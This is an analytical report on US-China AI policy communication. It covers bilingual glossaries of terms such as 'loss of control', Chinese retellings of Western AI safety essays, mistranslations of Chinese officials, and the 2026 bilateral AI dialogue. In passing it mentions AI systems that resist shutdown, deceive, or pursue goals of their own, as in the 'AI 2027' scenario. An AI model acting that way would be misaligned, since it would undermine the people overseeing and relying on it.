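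In this case the AI system may be doing exactly what its user asks, but the knowledge has escaped control. The Chinese word, *shikong* (失控), easily covers this, since Chinese speakers also use it for fires, crowds and tempers. American experts would normally call this misuse, and their entry on loss of control doesn't include it. If a Chinese expert proposed talks on *shikong*, an American counterpart might prepare to discuss AI systems that resist shutdown, without realizing that the agenda could include terrorism.

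The weapons category doesn't fit Li's own definition very well, which covers how a system behaves and whether humans can supervise it. Chinese also has an ordinary word for misuse, *lanyong* (滥用). Tsinghua CISS used it two months later in the title of a report on terrorists and criminals who exploit AI, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), and Li wrote one of the chapters. The glossary's broad use of *shikong* probably comes from the framework's wording, and other Chinese experts may well use the word more narrowly.

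The English version of the weapons passage also contains an error. It says that extremists may acquire this knowledge "Without insufficient management", which literally means when management is sufficient. The Chinese says the opposite (如不能有效管控, "if it cannot be effectively controlled"). Most readers will work out the intended meaning from context, but the error is unfortunate in a document meant to support precise understanding, especially in the passage where the two sides differ most. The entry credits the passage to the framework, so the error may not have started at Tsinghua.

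Li also suggests borrowing two tests that courts have used in international law to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. A state has "overall control" if it funds, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Li would put an AI system in the place of the armed group. If an army planned a drone campaign and one of the drones attacked a village without orders, the army would have overall control but not effective control. The American entry includes no similar tests. However, the tests determine who is responsible for an attack, and an army could be responsible for a drone that nobody could stop.

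### Earlier glossaries for nuclear weapons

American and Chinese scientists had already written a glossary on nuclear weapons together. By 2006, arms control groups from the US National Academy of Sciences and a Chinese peace association had been meeting for almost 20 years. Although they had bilingual members and interpreters, they found that they still understood some terms differently. Their *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* came out in 2008 with about 1,000 terms. One of the American authors was Alastair Iain Johnston, who later studied Xi's phrase "win the advantage".

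Most terms needed only a matching term in the other language. Where a term had one meaning in one language and several possible ones in the other, the scientists wrote a common definition and printed it in both. For terms with several meanings even within a single language, they recorded the different interpretations a reader might meet. "Nuclear weapon" needed four definitions, including one from NATO and one from the Russian government, according to Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms* (2009).

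One of the hardest entries was *shashou jian*, or "assassin's mace". American analysts use the phrase for a supposed Chinese strategy of defeating a stronger enemy with a sudden technological blow, perhaps in a war over Taiwan. The Chinese scientists dismissed it as American jargon and didn't want to include it. They agreed to include it when they learned that Jiang Zemin, a former president of China, had used it in a speech. The published entry describes a metal weapon thrown unexpectedly and a metaphor for a special skill used at a critical moment. By Physics Today's account, the two sides agreed on a definition that left out the meaning they had been arguing about. Joint definitions risk this kind of omission, which parallel lists can avoid.

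Governments took up the idea next. In 2011 the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) set up a working group led by China. They wanted to make their consultations more efficient, according to a joint statement reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). The group met three times in Beijing and produced the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2015), which has 227 entries. According to its foreword, the glossary has no legal status and its definitions don't bind anyone. China submitted a second edition to the treaty's review conference on behalf of all five, in a working paper by the P5 (2021). Xiao told the Brookings webinar that this example had encouraged the AI experts.

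Technical terms seem to be the easiest to agree on. According to an expert named Li, cited in The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016), a nuclear glossary with precise technical definitions lacked some of the terms on which Chinese and American thinking differs most. These included "arms race" and the distinction between deterrence, which uses nuclear weapons to keep things as they are, and compellence, which uses them to force a change. Experts who don't have to agree can include such terms more easily. The American AI list, for example, defines "strategic stability" as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational reason to attack first.

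### What anyone knows about their use

The best evidence that the 2008 glossary had an effect is the five-power glossary that governments produced after it. The National Academies say the first led to the second, though they are describing their own project. They planned to review the 2008 glossary's impact a year after publication, but their project page doesn't include the results.

Common definitions haven't brought the nuclear powers much closer to disarmament. A former British defence secretary who first proposed the five-power talks wrote the opening remarks to a report from the European Leadership Network (2020). He lists the common definitions among the five's achievements, but calls the group "a cartel" because so little disarmament has followed. The five governments may understand each other's terms and still want to keep their weapons.

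Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, credits the AI glossaries with helping to bring about the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. He told the Brookings webinar that this progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". That is unlikely, because by Brookings' own account the experts already agreed on the principle before the governments' first AI talks in May 2024, and the first glossaries came out that August. Neither glossary has an entry on nuclear launch decisions. The dialogue may still have helped the two presidents agree, but more likely through the experts' conversations than through the glossaries.

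The published lists also leave out much of what Dong valued about the work. The American list links to the Chinese ones, but neither its entry on loss of control nor the Chinese entry mentions the other side's definition or explains why the two differ. The experts presumably discussed this when they met. An official who wasn't there has to work it out by comparing the two documents, and could easily miss the mention of terrorists on the third page of Li's entry.

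Brookings and Tsinghua don't report any test of whether the glossaries have reduced misunderstanding, but the dialogue is a good setting for one. Its members already play war games about accidents caused by AI systems, sometimes in mixed American and Chinese teams. The organisers could give the glossaries to half the players, send everyone the same message about a "loss of control", and ask each player what they think has happened.

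## How Western AI safety essays are retold in Chinese

Specialists wrote the glossaries for other specialists, but many more people in China meet Western ideas about AI risk in popular articles, often on WeChat, a messaging app where media companies and individuals also publish. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examines 61 mainland Chinese sources that discuss four recent Western essays. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat who can read Chinese at a professional level, did the study on sabbatical as a fellow of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

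### Four essays and their Chinese readers

The authors of all four essays expect superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within a few years.

| Essay | Main argument | Chinese articles | Estimated readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024) | The United States should keep its lead with an AI version of the Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
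| "Superintelligence Strategy" (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027" (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) | A dated scenario of a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence | More than 20 | Over 1 million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Dario Amodei, 2026) | The main risks of powerful AI and how to defend against them | More than 20 | Over 1 million |

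Duff suggests that coverage grew because advanced AI was becoming a bigger topic in China, perhaps partly because of DeepSeek's success in early 2025. But "Superintelligence Strategy" came out after that success and got the fewest articles, so an essay's subject seems to matter as well as its date. News about an author matters too, as the returns of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund prompted a second wave of coverage of "Situational Awareness" about a year after its publication.

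The readership figures are rough. Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. One person who opens ten articles about the same essay adds ten views, so the number of readers may be well below the total number of views.

Duff considers the best coverage to be from two AI-focused WeChat accounts, AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心). Each has millions of followers, and mainstream sites regularly republish their articles. AI Era published a summary of Amodei's essay within a day, whereas Chinese standards often take a year to be translated into English. Financial outlets such as Sina Finance and Wall Street News (华尔街见闻) covered all four essays. The liveliest discussions were on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where threads on Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000 views. State-affiliated bodies showed less interest, though The Paper, a state media outlet, picked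 up two of the essays and a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy".

These outlets also copy from each other. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, which jeanne_ and eeeee posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, examines nine Chinese items from the first few days after that scenario came out. Several give its length as 76 pages, although it has 71. The wrong number is in the headline of AI Era's article, which appeared on WeChat, Sina Finance and The Paper. An omission can spread in the same way, so Duff's 61 sources probably reflect far fewer than 61 separate editorial decisions.

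### Neutral in tone

By Duff's count, 85 percent of the 61 sources (about 52) took no position on the essay they described. He calls the overall pattern "serious, sympathetic engagement". The figure is better evidence for "serious" than for "sympathetic", because taking no position doesn't express sympathy. Some of his examples are warmer. AI Era called Amodei "gentle and elegant" and compared the power of advanced AI to a sword of Damocles. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner while the front of their car is already over a cliff.

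The earlier sample was more divided. AI Era's article on "AI 2027" ended with critics who considered the scenario unscientific, and a blogger on Tencent News called it scare-mongering that was still worth reading. On Zhihu, some users dismissed it as "semi-science fiction", possibly written to sway American policy, while another took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had held up well. Many commenters objected to China's role as the antagonist. One asked why former OpenAI employees hate China when, by the commenter's figure, 28 percent of the company's staff are Chinese immigrants.

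### Missing passages about China

Only 43 percent of Duff's sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60 percent for "AI 2027" and 18 percent, or about four articles, for "The Adolescence of Technology". The difference probably comes from the two works' structure. In "AI 2027", a Chinese company called DeepCent is the American company's rival, so it is hard to retell the plot without China. Amodei deals with the Chinese government mainly in one of his five chapters, and an editor can cut that material without making the omission obvious.

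A low rate of mentions doesn't prove that anyone removed anything, since a short summary has to leave out most of an essay, and Duff gives no comparison with Western coverage. But neither brevity nor the Chinese language forces a summary of Amodei's essay to leave out its criticism of China. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), an American news summary, quotes the passage on China's surveillance state. A Taiwanese blogger's abridged Chinese version names the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as the main concern and keeps the argument against selling it chips.

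Some of the mainland changes are slight. A summary by the outlet 硅星GenAI discusses "misuse for seizing power", Amodei's own subheading, in general terms. The summary is accurate but incomplete, because it omits his explicit warning about the Chinese government. A headhunting firm's translation replaces "CCP" with "large state entities". This is harder to notice than a cut, and it changes the meaning, because a reader could take the phrase to include the American government.

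AI Era's timeline of "AI 2027" has eight entries, from late 2025 to December 2027, and none mentions China. It goes from early 2026, when programming becomes automated, to late 2026, when AI replaces some jobs, and omits the entry in between, in which China wakes up to the importance of advanced AI. The Tencent News blogger kept that entry and joked that China had woken up ahead of schedule, but cut the rest of the rivalry.

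Wall Street News made the most precise cut, publishing a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* without the paragraph on the CCP. That paragraph begins a list of actors who might use AI to seize power, which Amodei ranks "in order of severity": the CCP, democracies that are competitive in AI, other non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. If Wall Street News changed nothing else, its readers would have seen a list of threats that begins with democracies.

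### Who makes the cuts

Duff thinks that individual writers and editors made most of these choices without instructions from the state. The originals are freely accessible in mainland China, and some Chinese sources openly discuss the passages on China, which would be odd if the authorities had ordered everyone to suppress them. jeanne_ and eeeee also think self-censorship is likely, since authors who write about sensitive subjects risk losing their accounts or worse. Pessimism can be risky too. The New York Times' *China Punishes ‘Excessively Pessimistic’ Social Media Users* (2025) appeared three months before Amodei's essay, though dramatic warnings about AI were evidently still published.

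Writers on smaller platforms kept more of the sensitive material. A blogger called Liu Wei covered the scenario's most sensitive events, including Chinese spies stealing an American model and a Chinese AI betraying its makers, but referred to China by a nickname, "East Big" (东大). Liu's blog runs on WordPress, which is difficult to use from inside China, so he may live elsewhere. On Juejin, a programmer retold the race, the theft and even the parts about Taiwan in a post titled "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article", which had 24 views after two weeks. The programmer may have called it science fiction as cover, although other readers sincerely described it that way.

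State instructions are harder to rule out for the large outlets. Chinese authorities do intervene directly when they want a subject to disappear. The Carnegie Endowment describes a case in which they asked media platforms to retract a video where Xi could be heard discussing extreme longevity. Posts about it surged on Chinese social media and then vanished under official pressure. Nothing so visible happened to the four essays, but a quiet instruction to a few big outlets would produce the same pattern as caution among their editors, with heavy cuts in mainstream media and lighter ones on personal blogs. Jeanne_ and eeeee leave open whether the author, an editor, the publisher or someone higher up removed China from AI Era's timeline.

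The accessibility of the originals is also weaker evidence than it looks. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that China blocks foreign sites by adding them to a list, and that even popular new sites can stay off it for months. "AI 2027" was still accessible about a year after publication, which makes delay a less likely explanation, but the censors may not care about a long English document. Jeanne_ and eeeee suggest that censors prioritise material that could mobilise large numbers of people.

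Duff's other explanation is that Chinese readers care more about new technology than about geopolitics. This would explain why "Superintelligence Strategy", which is largely about deterrence between the two countries, got only six articles. But that essay is also politically sensitive, so self-censorship would explain the low number equally well. Lack of interest can explain why a short summary concentrates on the technology, but it can't easily explain why someone would translate almost all of a very long essay and drop one paragraph, or replace "CCP" with another phrase. The many complaints about anti-China bias in the Zhihu thread on "AI 2027" also suggest that plenty of readers are interested in geopolitics.

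Chinese coverage of friendlier material can partly test whether political caution explains the gaps in coverage of the essays. In April 2026 several Chinese sites carried a commentary on Senator Bernie Sanders's panel about AI and human extinction. It stressed Sanders's fears and his proposal for a treaty like those of the Cold War. Geopolitics was evidently acceptable when an American was proposing cooperation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) would make a better comparison, because it reviews scientific evidence and presumably contains less that an editor would cut. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) introduced it to readers of Fudan University's AI governance centre in February 2026. This notice links to a longer article on WeChat but doesn't mention a full Chinese edition. If Chinese summaries of the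 report turned out to be as complete as Western ones, political caution would look like the main reason for the gaps.

### What a reader of the Chinese version learns

The Wall Street News translation keeps nearly all of Amodei's views on the technology, including his case that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control and his fear that they will help amateurs make biological weapons. It also retains his general warning about authoritarian governments, but omits his view that the CCP has "hands down the clearest path to the AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare".

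In the missing paragraph, Amodei also explains why he considers it so important to stop the CCP from taking the lead in AI, the basis for his opposition to selling it advanced chips. He denies any hostility toward China, expresses admiration for its people and says they are the most likely victims of the repression he fears. Without this explanation, a Chinese reader who later hears that the head of Anthropic wants to keep chips out of China may conclude that he is just protecting his company or his country.

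Cutting the politics can also weaken the safety argument. In *AI 2027*, the race between the United States and China helps explain why anyone would keep building a dangerous system. Researchers find signs that their AI has goals of its own, but both countries cut corners because they fear falling behind. Without the race, readers learn that AI might escape human control but not why sensible people would let that happen. The race is also the part of the problem that the two governments could address together.

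Retellings sometimes omit the technical warning itself. A Bilibili user posted a subtitled 46-minute excerpt from a three-hour podcast interview with two of the scenario's authors, but it ends before the sections on misalignment and the race with China. Liu Wei's unusually frank post leaves out the scenario's second ending, in which humans slow down and keep some control, which makes the disaster seem inevitable.

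These retellings leave out much of the hostility in American writing, much as official English versions of Chinese speeches often tone down China's ambitions. A reader who relied on either would think the other country friendlier than it is.

### Influence on officials and laboratories

Duff argues that writers at outlets such as AI Era and Synced "may have significant influence" over policymakers and important employees of Chinese AI companies, but the study doesn't measure this influence. View counts don't show whether readers are regulators, engineers or students, and Duff didn't interview or survey any readers.

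He relies instead on research by Matt Sheehan, who found that Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers follow foreign debates on AI and bring them into the making of regulations. This makes the influence plausible. But according to Sheehan's 2024 article for the Carnegie Endowment, it was at first unclear whether even the warnings of Gao Wen, a scientist who has led a Politburo study session, were reaching government deliberations. The effect of a WeChat article will therefore be very hard to detect.

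Many of the people Duff has in mind also don't need WeChat to follow the Western debate. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* recounts that in June 2026 Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai (the name Zhipu uses abroad), told Elon Musk on X that China would match Anthropic's Mythos model before the end of the year. Policy scholars read the originals too. Four days after Amodei published another essay on 11 June 2026, Fudan's centre released an analysis of it. CGAIG's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) notes that he discusses the geopolitical order as well as regulation. Readers like these probably know what Amodei thinks of the CCP, whatever Wall Street News leaves out. So if they worry about losing control of AI, that worry may not come from the popular articles.

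It is hard to judge the articles' effect from public opinion. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* reports that Chinese people appear much more optimistic about AI than people in much of the West. This is consistent with the warnings having had little effect, but a million readers are less than 0.1 percent of China's population, so even a large change in their views would not show up in a national poll.

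Duff also suggests that organisers of dialogues between the two countries can assume tech-literate Chinese participants know the Western arguments, and so can move on to practical measures sooner. That assumption is probably right for the arguments about loss of control, but it is riskier for those about national rivalry, which most of the articles don't mention and which diplomats would most need to discuss. An organiser could ask participants beforehand which essays they have read, and in which language.

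An essay's influence inside a company might show up in the company's own safety tests. China Media Project, which doubts that Chinese and Western developers mean the same thing by safety, accepts that Chinese AI companies have internal benchmarks in addition to the tests the regulator requires. An engineer who was alarmed by "AI 2027" could add a test for deception there without waiting for a new law. Outsiders rarely see those benchmarks, but they can look for the retellings' wrong page count in the papers and policy reports that companies and think tanks publish. If a Chinese policy report called "AI 2027" a 76-page document, its author had very likely read one of the retellings.

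## Documented misreadings and what followed from them

The wrong page count in Chinese articles about "AI 2027" did no harm, but a wrong phrase in a government report can, because officials and commentators may quote it for years. One scholar has examined such a case in unusual detail, involving a line by Xi Jinping that is unrelated to AI.

### "The dominant position"

In January 2013, shortly after becoming head of the Communist Party, Xi gave a closed-door speech to its Central Committee. Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, published a long version in 2019. In it, Xi says socialist China will have to live alongside more developed capitalist countries for a long time. He says the Party should therefore concentrate on China's own affairs, raise living standards and build a socialism superior to capitalism, which would lay a foundation for 赢得主动、赢得优势、赢得未来 (literally, "win the initiative, win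 the advantage, win the future").

In *Xi Jinping in Translation* (Palladium, 2019), the writer Tanner Greer translates a phrase of Xi's as "a future where we will win the initiative and have the dominant position". Greer's introduction describes this as a dominant position "in world affairs", which Xi doesn't say in the passage. The U.S. State Department's *The Elements of the China Challenge* (2020) used Greer's wording twice, first at the head of its opening chapter. It concluded that Xi "means displacing the United States as the world's foremost power" and remaking world order to suit the Party.

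Johnston published his correction in February 2022, beginning with the punctuation. The three "wins" are separated by a special comma that Chinese uses for lists, so the grammar doesn't make one of them the result of another. Greer's version turns the last item, the future, into the time when China will enjoy the other two, so the sentence ends on dominance. The order hardly seems to matter in Chinese. About a quarter of the newspaper articles that use the phrase put advantage before initiative, and Xi also varies the order.

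The disputed word is *youshi* (优势). Johnston concedes that dictionaries give "dominant position" as one translation, though he would expect a writer who meant that to add the Chinese word for "position". *Youshi* can also mean "superiority" or "advantage", as in "competitive advantage". China's own translators have consistently chosen milder translations than Greer's.

| English version | Wording |
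|---|---|
| Greer, 2019 | "win the initiative and have the dominant position" |
| China Daily, 2013 | "gain initiative and advantages to win the future" |
| Second volume of Xi's collected statements | "to gain competitiveness, win the initiative, seize the future" |
| Official translation of the 2013 speech, 2024 | "seize the initiative, win the competitive edge, and secure our future" |

These versions can't settle the matter on their own, because official English is often milder than the Chinese, as Mokry found. The 2024 translators may also have known that Americans were arguing about the phrase. The China Daily wording is better evidence because it predates the argument by years.

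Johnston's strongest evidence for the correction is how the phrase is used elsewhere. The website of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, had 24 pages containing the phrase, on subjects from manufacturing to Covid-19. Other writers promise the three wins to the city of Hohhot and to students who take their education seriously. Xi told officials in 2017 that they could win all three by getting better at applying Marxism. "Dominant position" would make little sense in most of these contexts.

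The phrase rarely appears in writing about foreign policy, where it should be common if it were a code for China's global strategy. Johnston found 381 articles that deal mainly with "Xi Jinping's diplomatic thought", and only one uses it. It appears twice in 2,700 pages of Xi's public speeches, and not at all in three internally circulated volumes of speeches to the military. Even the words about a socialism superior to capitalism go back to a 1987 remark by Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader, about ending poverty at home.

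Even if the slogan is vague in most places, it may have had a more specific meaning here. In the paragraph before the three wins, Xi compares China with the West in economics, technology and military strength, so a listener could reasonably have understood "advantage" as advantage over the capitalist countries. Xi does not say in the sentence about the three wins that China will rule over them. The official translation is also not always milder than Greer's. In the earlier paragraph, it has Western countries "dominate" these fields for a long time, while Greer writes only of Western "advantages".

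### What the translation changed

Axios' *Scoop* (2020) described the State Department's report as a blueprint for America's response to China, inspired by the 1947 article in which the diplomat George Kennan introduced the idea of containing the Soviet Union. Hal Brands, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, then cited the translated line in an article calling the debate over China's intentions "growing stale". William Stanton, a former head of the unofficial American embassy in Taiwan, used it to argue that China wants to impose its kind of socialism on the world.

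Johnston objects above all to the idea that one phrase could end that debate. He doesn't point to any decision that an official made because of the phrase. Greer's translation came out in 2019, but by the U.S. State Department's own account, the Trump administration had set out its break with earlier China policy in documents going back to the National Security Strategy of 2017. The translation can't have caused the harder policy, though it may have made the policy easier to defend.

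The Asan Forum's *The Persistent, Soaring Ambitions of Xi Jinping’s “New Era” for China*, an article on Party ideology, replies to the correction in a long footnote. It calls the suggestion that Greer's translation misled American policymakers "not convincing" and argues that the case for a long-term contest between the two systems doesn't depend on how anyone translates *youshi*. Even with the softest wording available, "more favorable position", the rest of the speech would still describe a rivalry between capitalism and socialism that socialism is bound to win.

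The Asan Forum also draws on later texts. In 2017 Xi set the goal of China becoming a leading country in national power and international influence by mid-century. In 2021 the Party declared in a resolution that the worldwide contest between socialism and capitalism had shifted in favour of socialism. These texts state ambition more directly than the three wins, and they are among the Party's most authoritative documents.

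This reply supports the State Department's picture of China much better than it supports the translation. Johnston allows that there may be other evidence of global ambitions, so both sides could be right. But rivalry with the West is a weaker claim than a plan to impose socialism on other countries, and one of the speeches that The Asan Forum quotes is evidence against the stronger claim. In 2023 Xi told officials that China had no intention of exporting its model, although he expected some developing countries to borrow from it. He was speaking to Party officials, and the fuller text came out only at the end of 2024, which makes it less likely that he meant the remark only as reassurance.

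### Wang Yi's advice to Marco Rubio

On 24 January 2025, four days after Marco Rubio was confirmed as secretary of state, he spoke by phone with the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi. In the Chinese account of the call, Wang told him to *hao zi wei zhi* (好自为之). According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), a teacher or boss typically uses the phrase to warn a student or employee to behave. Rubio had often criticised China as a senator, and China had sanctioned him twice in 2020.

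The English version, *Wang Yi Has a Phone Call with U.S. Secretary of State* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), reads "I hope you will act accordingly". The sentence before it says that big countries should act in a manner befitting their status, so an English reader would take "accordingly" to mean "as a big country should" and read a personal admonition as a general principle.

Journalists made the phrase sound sterner. The Star's *In phone call, China’s Wang tells Rubio leaders have set tone* (2025) used "conduct yourself well", Bloomberg used "conduct yourself properly", and the Associated Press summed up the message as "Behave yourself". The article republished by Pearls and Irritations went furthest, saying that the phrase, when used as a warning, means roughly "you had better know what you are doing or you will face the consequences".

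The phrase has no agreed correct translation. The foreign ministry has in the past translated it as "make the right choice" and as "be very prudent about what they say or do". Zichen Wang, a researcher at a Chinese think tank, told the Associated Press that the vagueness is intentional, because it lets a diplomat deliver a veiled warning and stay polite. A translation with one clear meaning, whether mild or harsh, loses this ambiguity. Chinese state media openly acknowledged the warning to foreign readers, however. Global Times (2025) wrote in English that the world's media had translated the phrase differently "but its sense of warning was received".

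MultiLingual reports that Rubio denied Wang had warned him and accused Beijing of "playing games". He may have been right about the call, since the ministry's statement is a summary and doesn't record what the interpreter said to him. Bell suggests that the English version can be closer to what was actually said. If that happened here, Rubio heard something fairly bland, while readers in China read that their foreign minister had rebuked him.

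The American statement about the call left the phrase out, and the news reports mention no policy change on either side. Rubio's distrust of official translations predates the dispute, since he made his "never right" remark before the call.

### Mistakes by people who read Chinese

Reading the original Chinese, as Rubio advises, wouldn't have prevented the errors that RAND analysts alleged in October 2025, because all the specialists they criticised are proficient in the language. One of them, Rush Doshi, had translated a term as "offensive moves" instead of "taking the initiative" in a 2021 book, which offered the term as evidence that China had adopted a more assertive strategy over a decade earlier. Doshi later worked on the National Security Council under President Biden.

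Another of RAND's examples, reported in Pearls and Irritations, is a 2012 speech in which Xi called China's contradictions with Western countries *feichang jianrui*. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote with two co-authors in 2022 that a Chinese military textbook took the phrase to mean "violent". The RAND analysts would translate it as very "acute" or "pointed", and they note that Xi was discussing ideology and political systems, not armed conflict. But if the textbook does explain Xi's words that way, the harsh reading came from Chinese military writers, and the disagreement is about whether they speak for Xi, which a better translation wouldn't resolve.

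The same newspaper article also describes a misreading of a short exchange between Xi and Vladimir Putin, caught on camera in 2023 as Xi was leaving the Kremlin. Pottinger and Mike Gallagher, a former congressman, quoted Xi as saying of the great changes in the world that "we are the ones driving these changes together". They inferred that he saw himself as one of the architects of worldwide turmoil. In the newspaper's translation, Xi says only that "this" is part of the changes of the century and suggests that he and Putin promote it together. The clip doesn't include the whole conversation, so it is unclear what "this" was, and it may have been something as modest as a trade deal.

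According to RAND's study, such readings together fed a growing belief in the United States that China's intentions are so fixed and uncompromising that seeking a stable balance on particular issues is pointless. That belief would discourage any negotiation with China, including one about AI. But Pearls and Irritations reports no negotiation abandoned because of a translation, and it includes no response from the people RAND accused. Doshi and Pottinger also draw on much more than these phrases, so correcting the phrases might not change their conclusions.

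Some suspected misreadings can't be checked because there is no record of the original words. In October 2025 the Financial Times, citing an unnamed American official, reported that the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang had threatened the United States with "hellfire". The word puzzled Chinese commentators because Chinese has no everyday equivalent. Many guessed that Li had used the idiom *wan huo zi fen*, "those who play with fire will get burned", which Chinese officials often use about Taiwan. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The US treasury secretary publicly called Li "unhinged", but the two countries still held their next round of trade talks later that month.

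### Which autonomous weapons China would ban

None of those cases concerns AI, but China's position on autonomous weapons could easily cause a similar misunderstanding. In 2018 China called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Someone who knew only that might well assume that China supports a broad ban. Even a perfect translation of "fully autonomous" wouldn't prevent this, because the misunderstanding would come from how narrowly China defines such weapons.

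A 2022 Chinese working paper, quoted in Tsinghua CISS's glossary, divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. It lists five characteristics of unacceptable weapons. The American definition, which Brookings takes from a 2023 Pentagon directive, has a single test, which is whether a weapon "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition explicitly includes weapons that a supervising operator can override.

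Suppose an army installs a gun on a closed stretch of border. The gun detects anyone who crosses and fires without asking permission, but a soldier watching on a screen can switch it off, and its software never changes. Under the American definition, it is an autonomous weapon. Under the Chinese criteria, it comes out like this:

| Chinese criterion | Meaning | Does the gun meet it? |
|---|---|---|
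| Lethality | It carries enough force to kill | Yes |
| Full autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole mission | Probably not, since the soldier can step in |
| Irreversibility | Nobody can stop it after activation | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets | Arguable, since it fires at anyone but only in one place |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and develops beyond what humans predicted | No |

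If a weapon has to meet all five criteria, China's ban would not cover the gun. It would cover very little, since few armies would want a weapon that they can't stop, that kills indiscriminately and that changes unpredictably. The working paper also warns that "general prohibitions or restrictions may undermine the legitimate defense capabilities of countries".

The criteria leave some weapons between acceptable and unacceptable. If the army removes the gun's off switch, the gun still doesn't learn, so it doesn't have all five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. But it isn't acceptable either, because the paper requires acceptable weapons to allow human intervention at any time. The English version in the glossary says that unacceptable weapons "should meet, but not be limited to" the five characteristics, so a negotiator would have to ask whether a weapon with only three or four of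 them could also count.

An American diplomat who heard "ban" and applied the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon would expect China to give up a border gun with an off switch. If China refused, the diplomat might conclude that it had broken its word, although its published criteria never covered such a gun. This example is hypothetical and is not evidence that any official has made this mistake.

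Translators face a similar choice with a term in a Politburo text of April 2023. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly every kind of mental work. It can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many different tasks. The first translation suggests that China's leaders had embraced the goal of human-level AI, and the second that they wanted more products like ChatGPT. The term alone doesn't show which they meant, so it is premature to call either translation a misreading. As with *anquan*, a translator can at least give the reader both possibilities.

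### How common such mistakes are

These cases can't show how common mistranslations are, or whether they usually make China sound more aggressive or less. RAND's examples all make it sound more aggressive, but its analysts were criticising writers with a pessimistic view of China's intentions. A study of more optimistic writers might find translations that are too mild. Official English translations can also be too strong. The Asan Forum points out that one rendered Xi's 2017 goal for the middle of the century as "a global leader", although the Chinese text has no word for "global".

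To estimate an error rate, someone would have to draw a random sample of translated passages from policy reports, have several translators who don't know the source retranslate the Chinese, and count how many published versions differ enough from the new ones to change a conclusion. Johnston proposes double-blind peer review for important translations, in which neither the translator nor the reviewer knows who the other is. If reviewers kept a tally of their corrections, analysts would have a rough idea of how much to trust a typical translation, at least among those important enough to review.

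Johnston also suggests adding notes that give alternative translations and explain the author's choice, and creating a wiki where language experts could comment on one another's versions. The notes would be the easiest to adopt, and CSET already uses footnotes this way. Peer review would take longer, and some Chinese AI standards already take more than a year to appear in English. Such review probably makes sense only for phrases that are central to an argument, as "the dominant position" was.

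It is even harder to tell whether a better translation would have changed policy. Pearls and Irritations recalls the most famous example, Nikita Khrushchev's 1956 remark, which Western audiences heard as "we will bury you". Many scholars now think "we will outlive you" would have been closer, since Marxists expected socialism to eventually replace capitalism. People have wondered for decades whether a different interpreter would have changed the Cold War, but this can't be tested, and the United States and the Soviet Union had many other reasons for hostility.

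Early drafts of the State Department's report, if they survive, may show whether its writers had decided what Xi wanted before they came across Greer's translation.

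## Joint statements, incident channels and verification in two languages

At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced the same AI agreement under different names. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). China called it an AI dialogue in both its Chinese and English versions. A news report, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), quotes both English passages, and Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) has the Chinese original.

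| | White House | China's official English | Chinese original, word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | China-US artificial intelligence dialogue (中美人工智能对话) |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment of" it | The two sides agree to establish it (同意建立) |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | This November (今年11月) |
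| Second promise | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | A communication channel for artificial intelligence incidents (人工智能事件的沟通渠道) |

The two English passages match almost word for word except for the name, so the governments very likely worked from a shared draft and each put in its own term. A translator's mistake can't explain the difference, because China's English version also uses "AI". The other differences are small. In the American version the dialogue already exists, while in the Chinese version the two sides have only agreed to create it.

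None of the three versions of this passage contains "safety", "security" or *anquan*, so nobody had to choose between the two English words. Two news headlines added "safety": ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

### Where "super intelligence" came from

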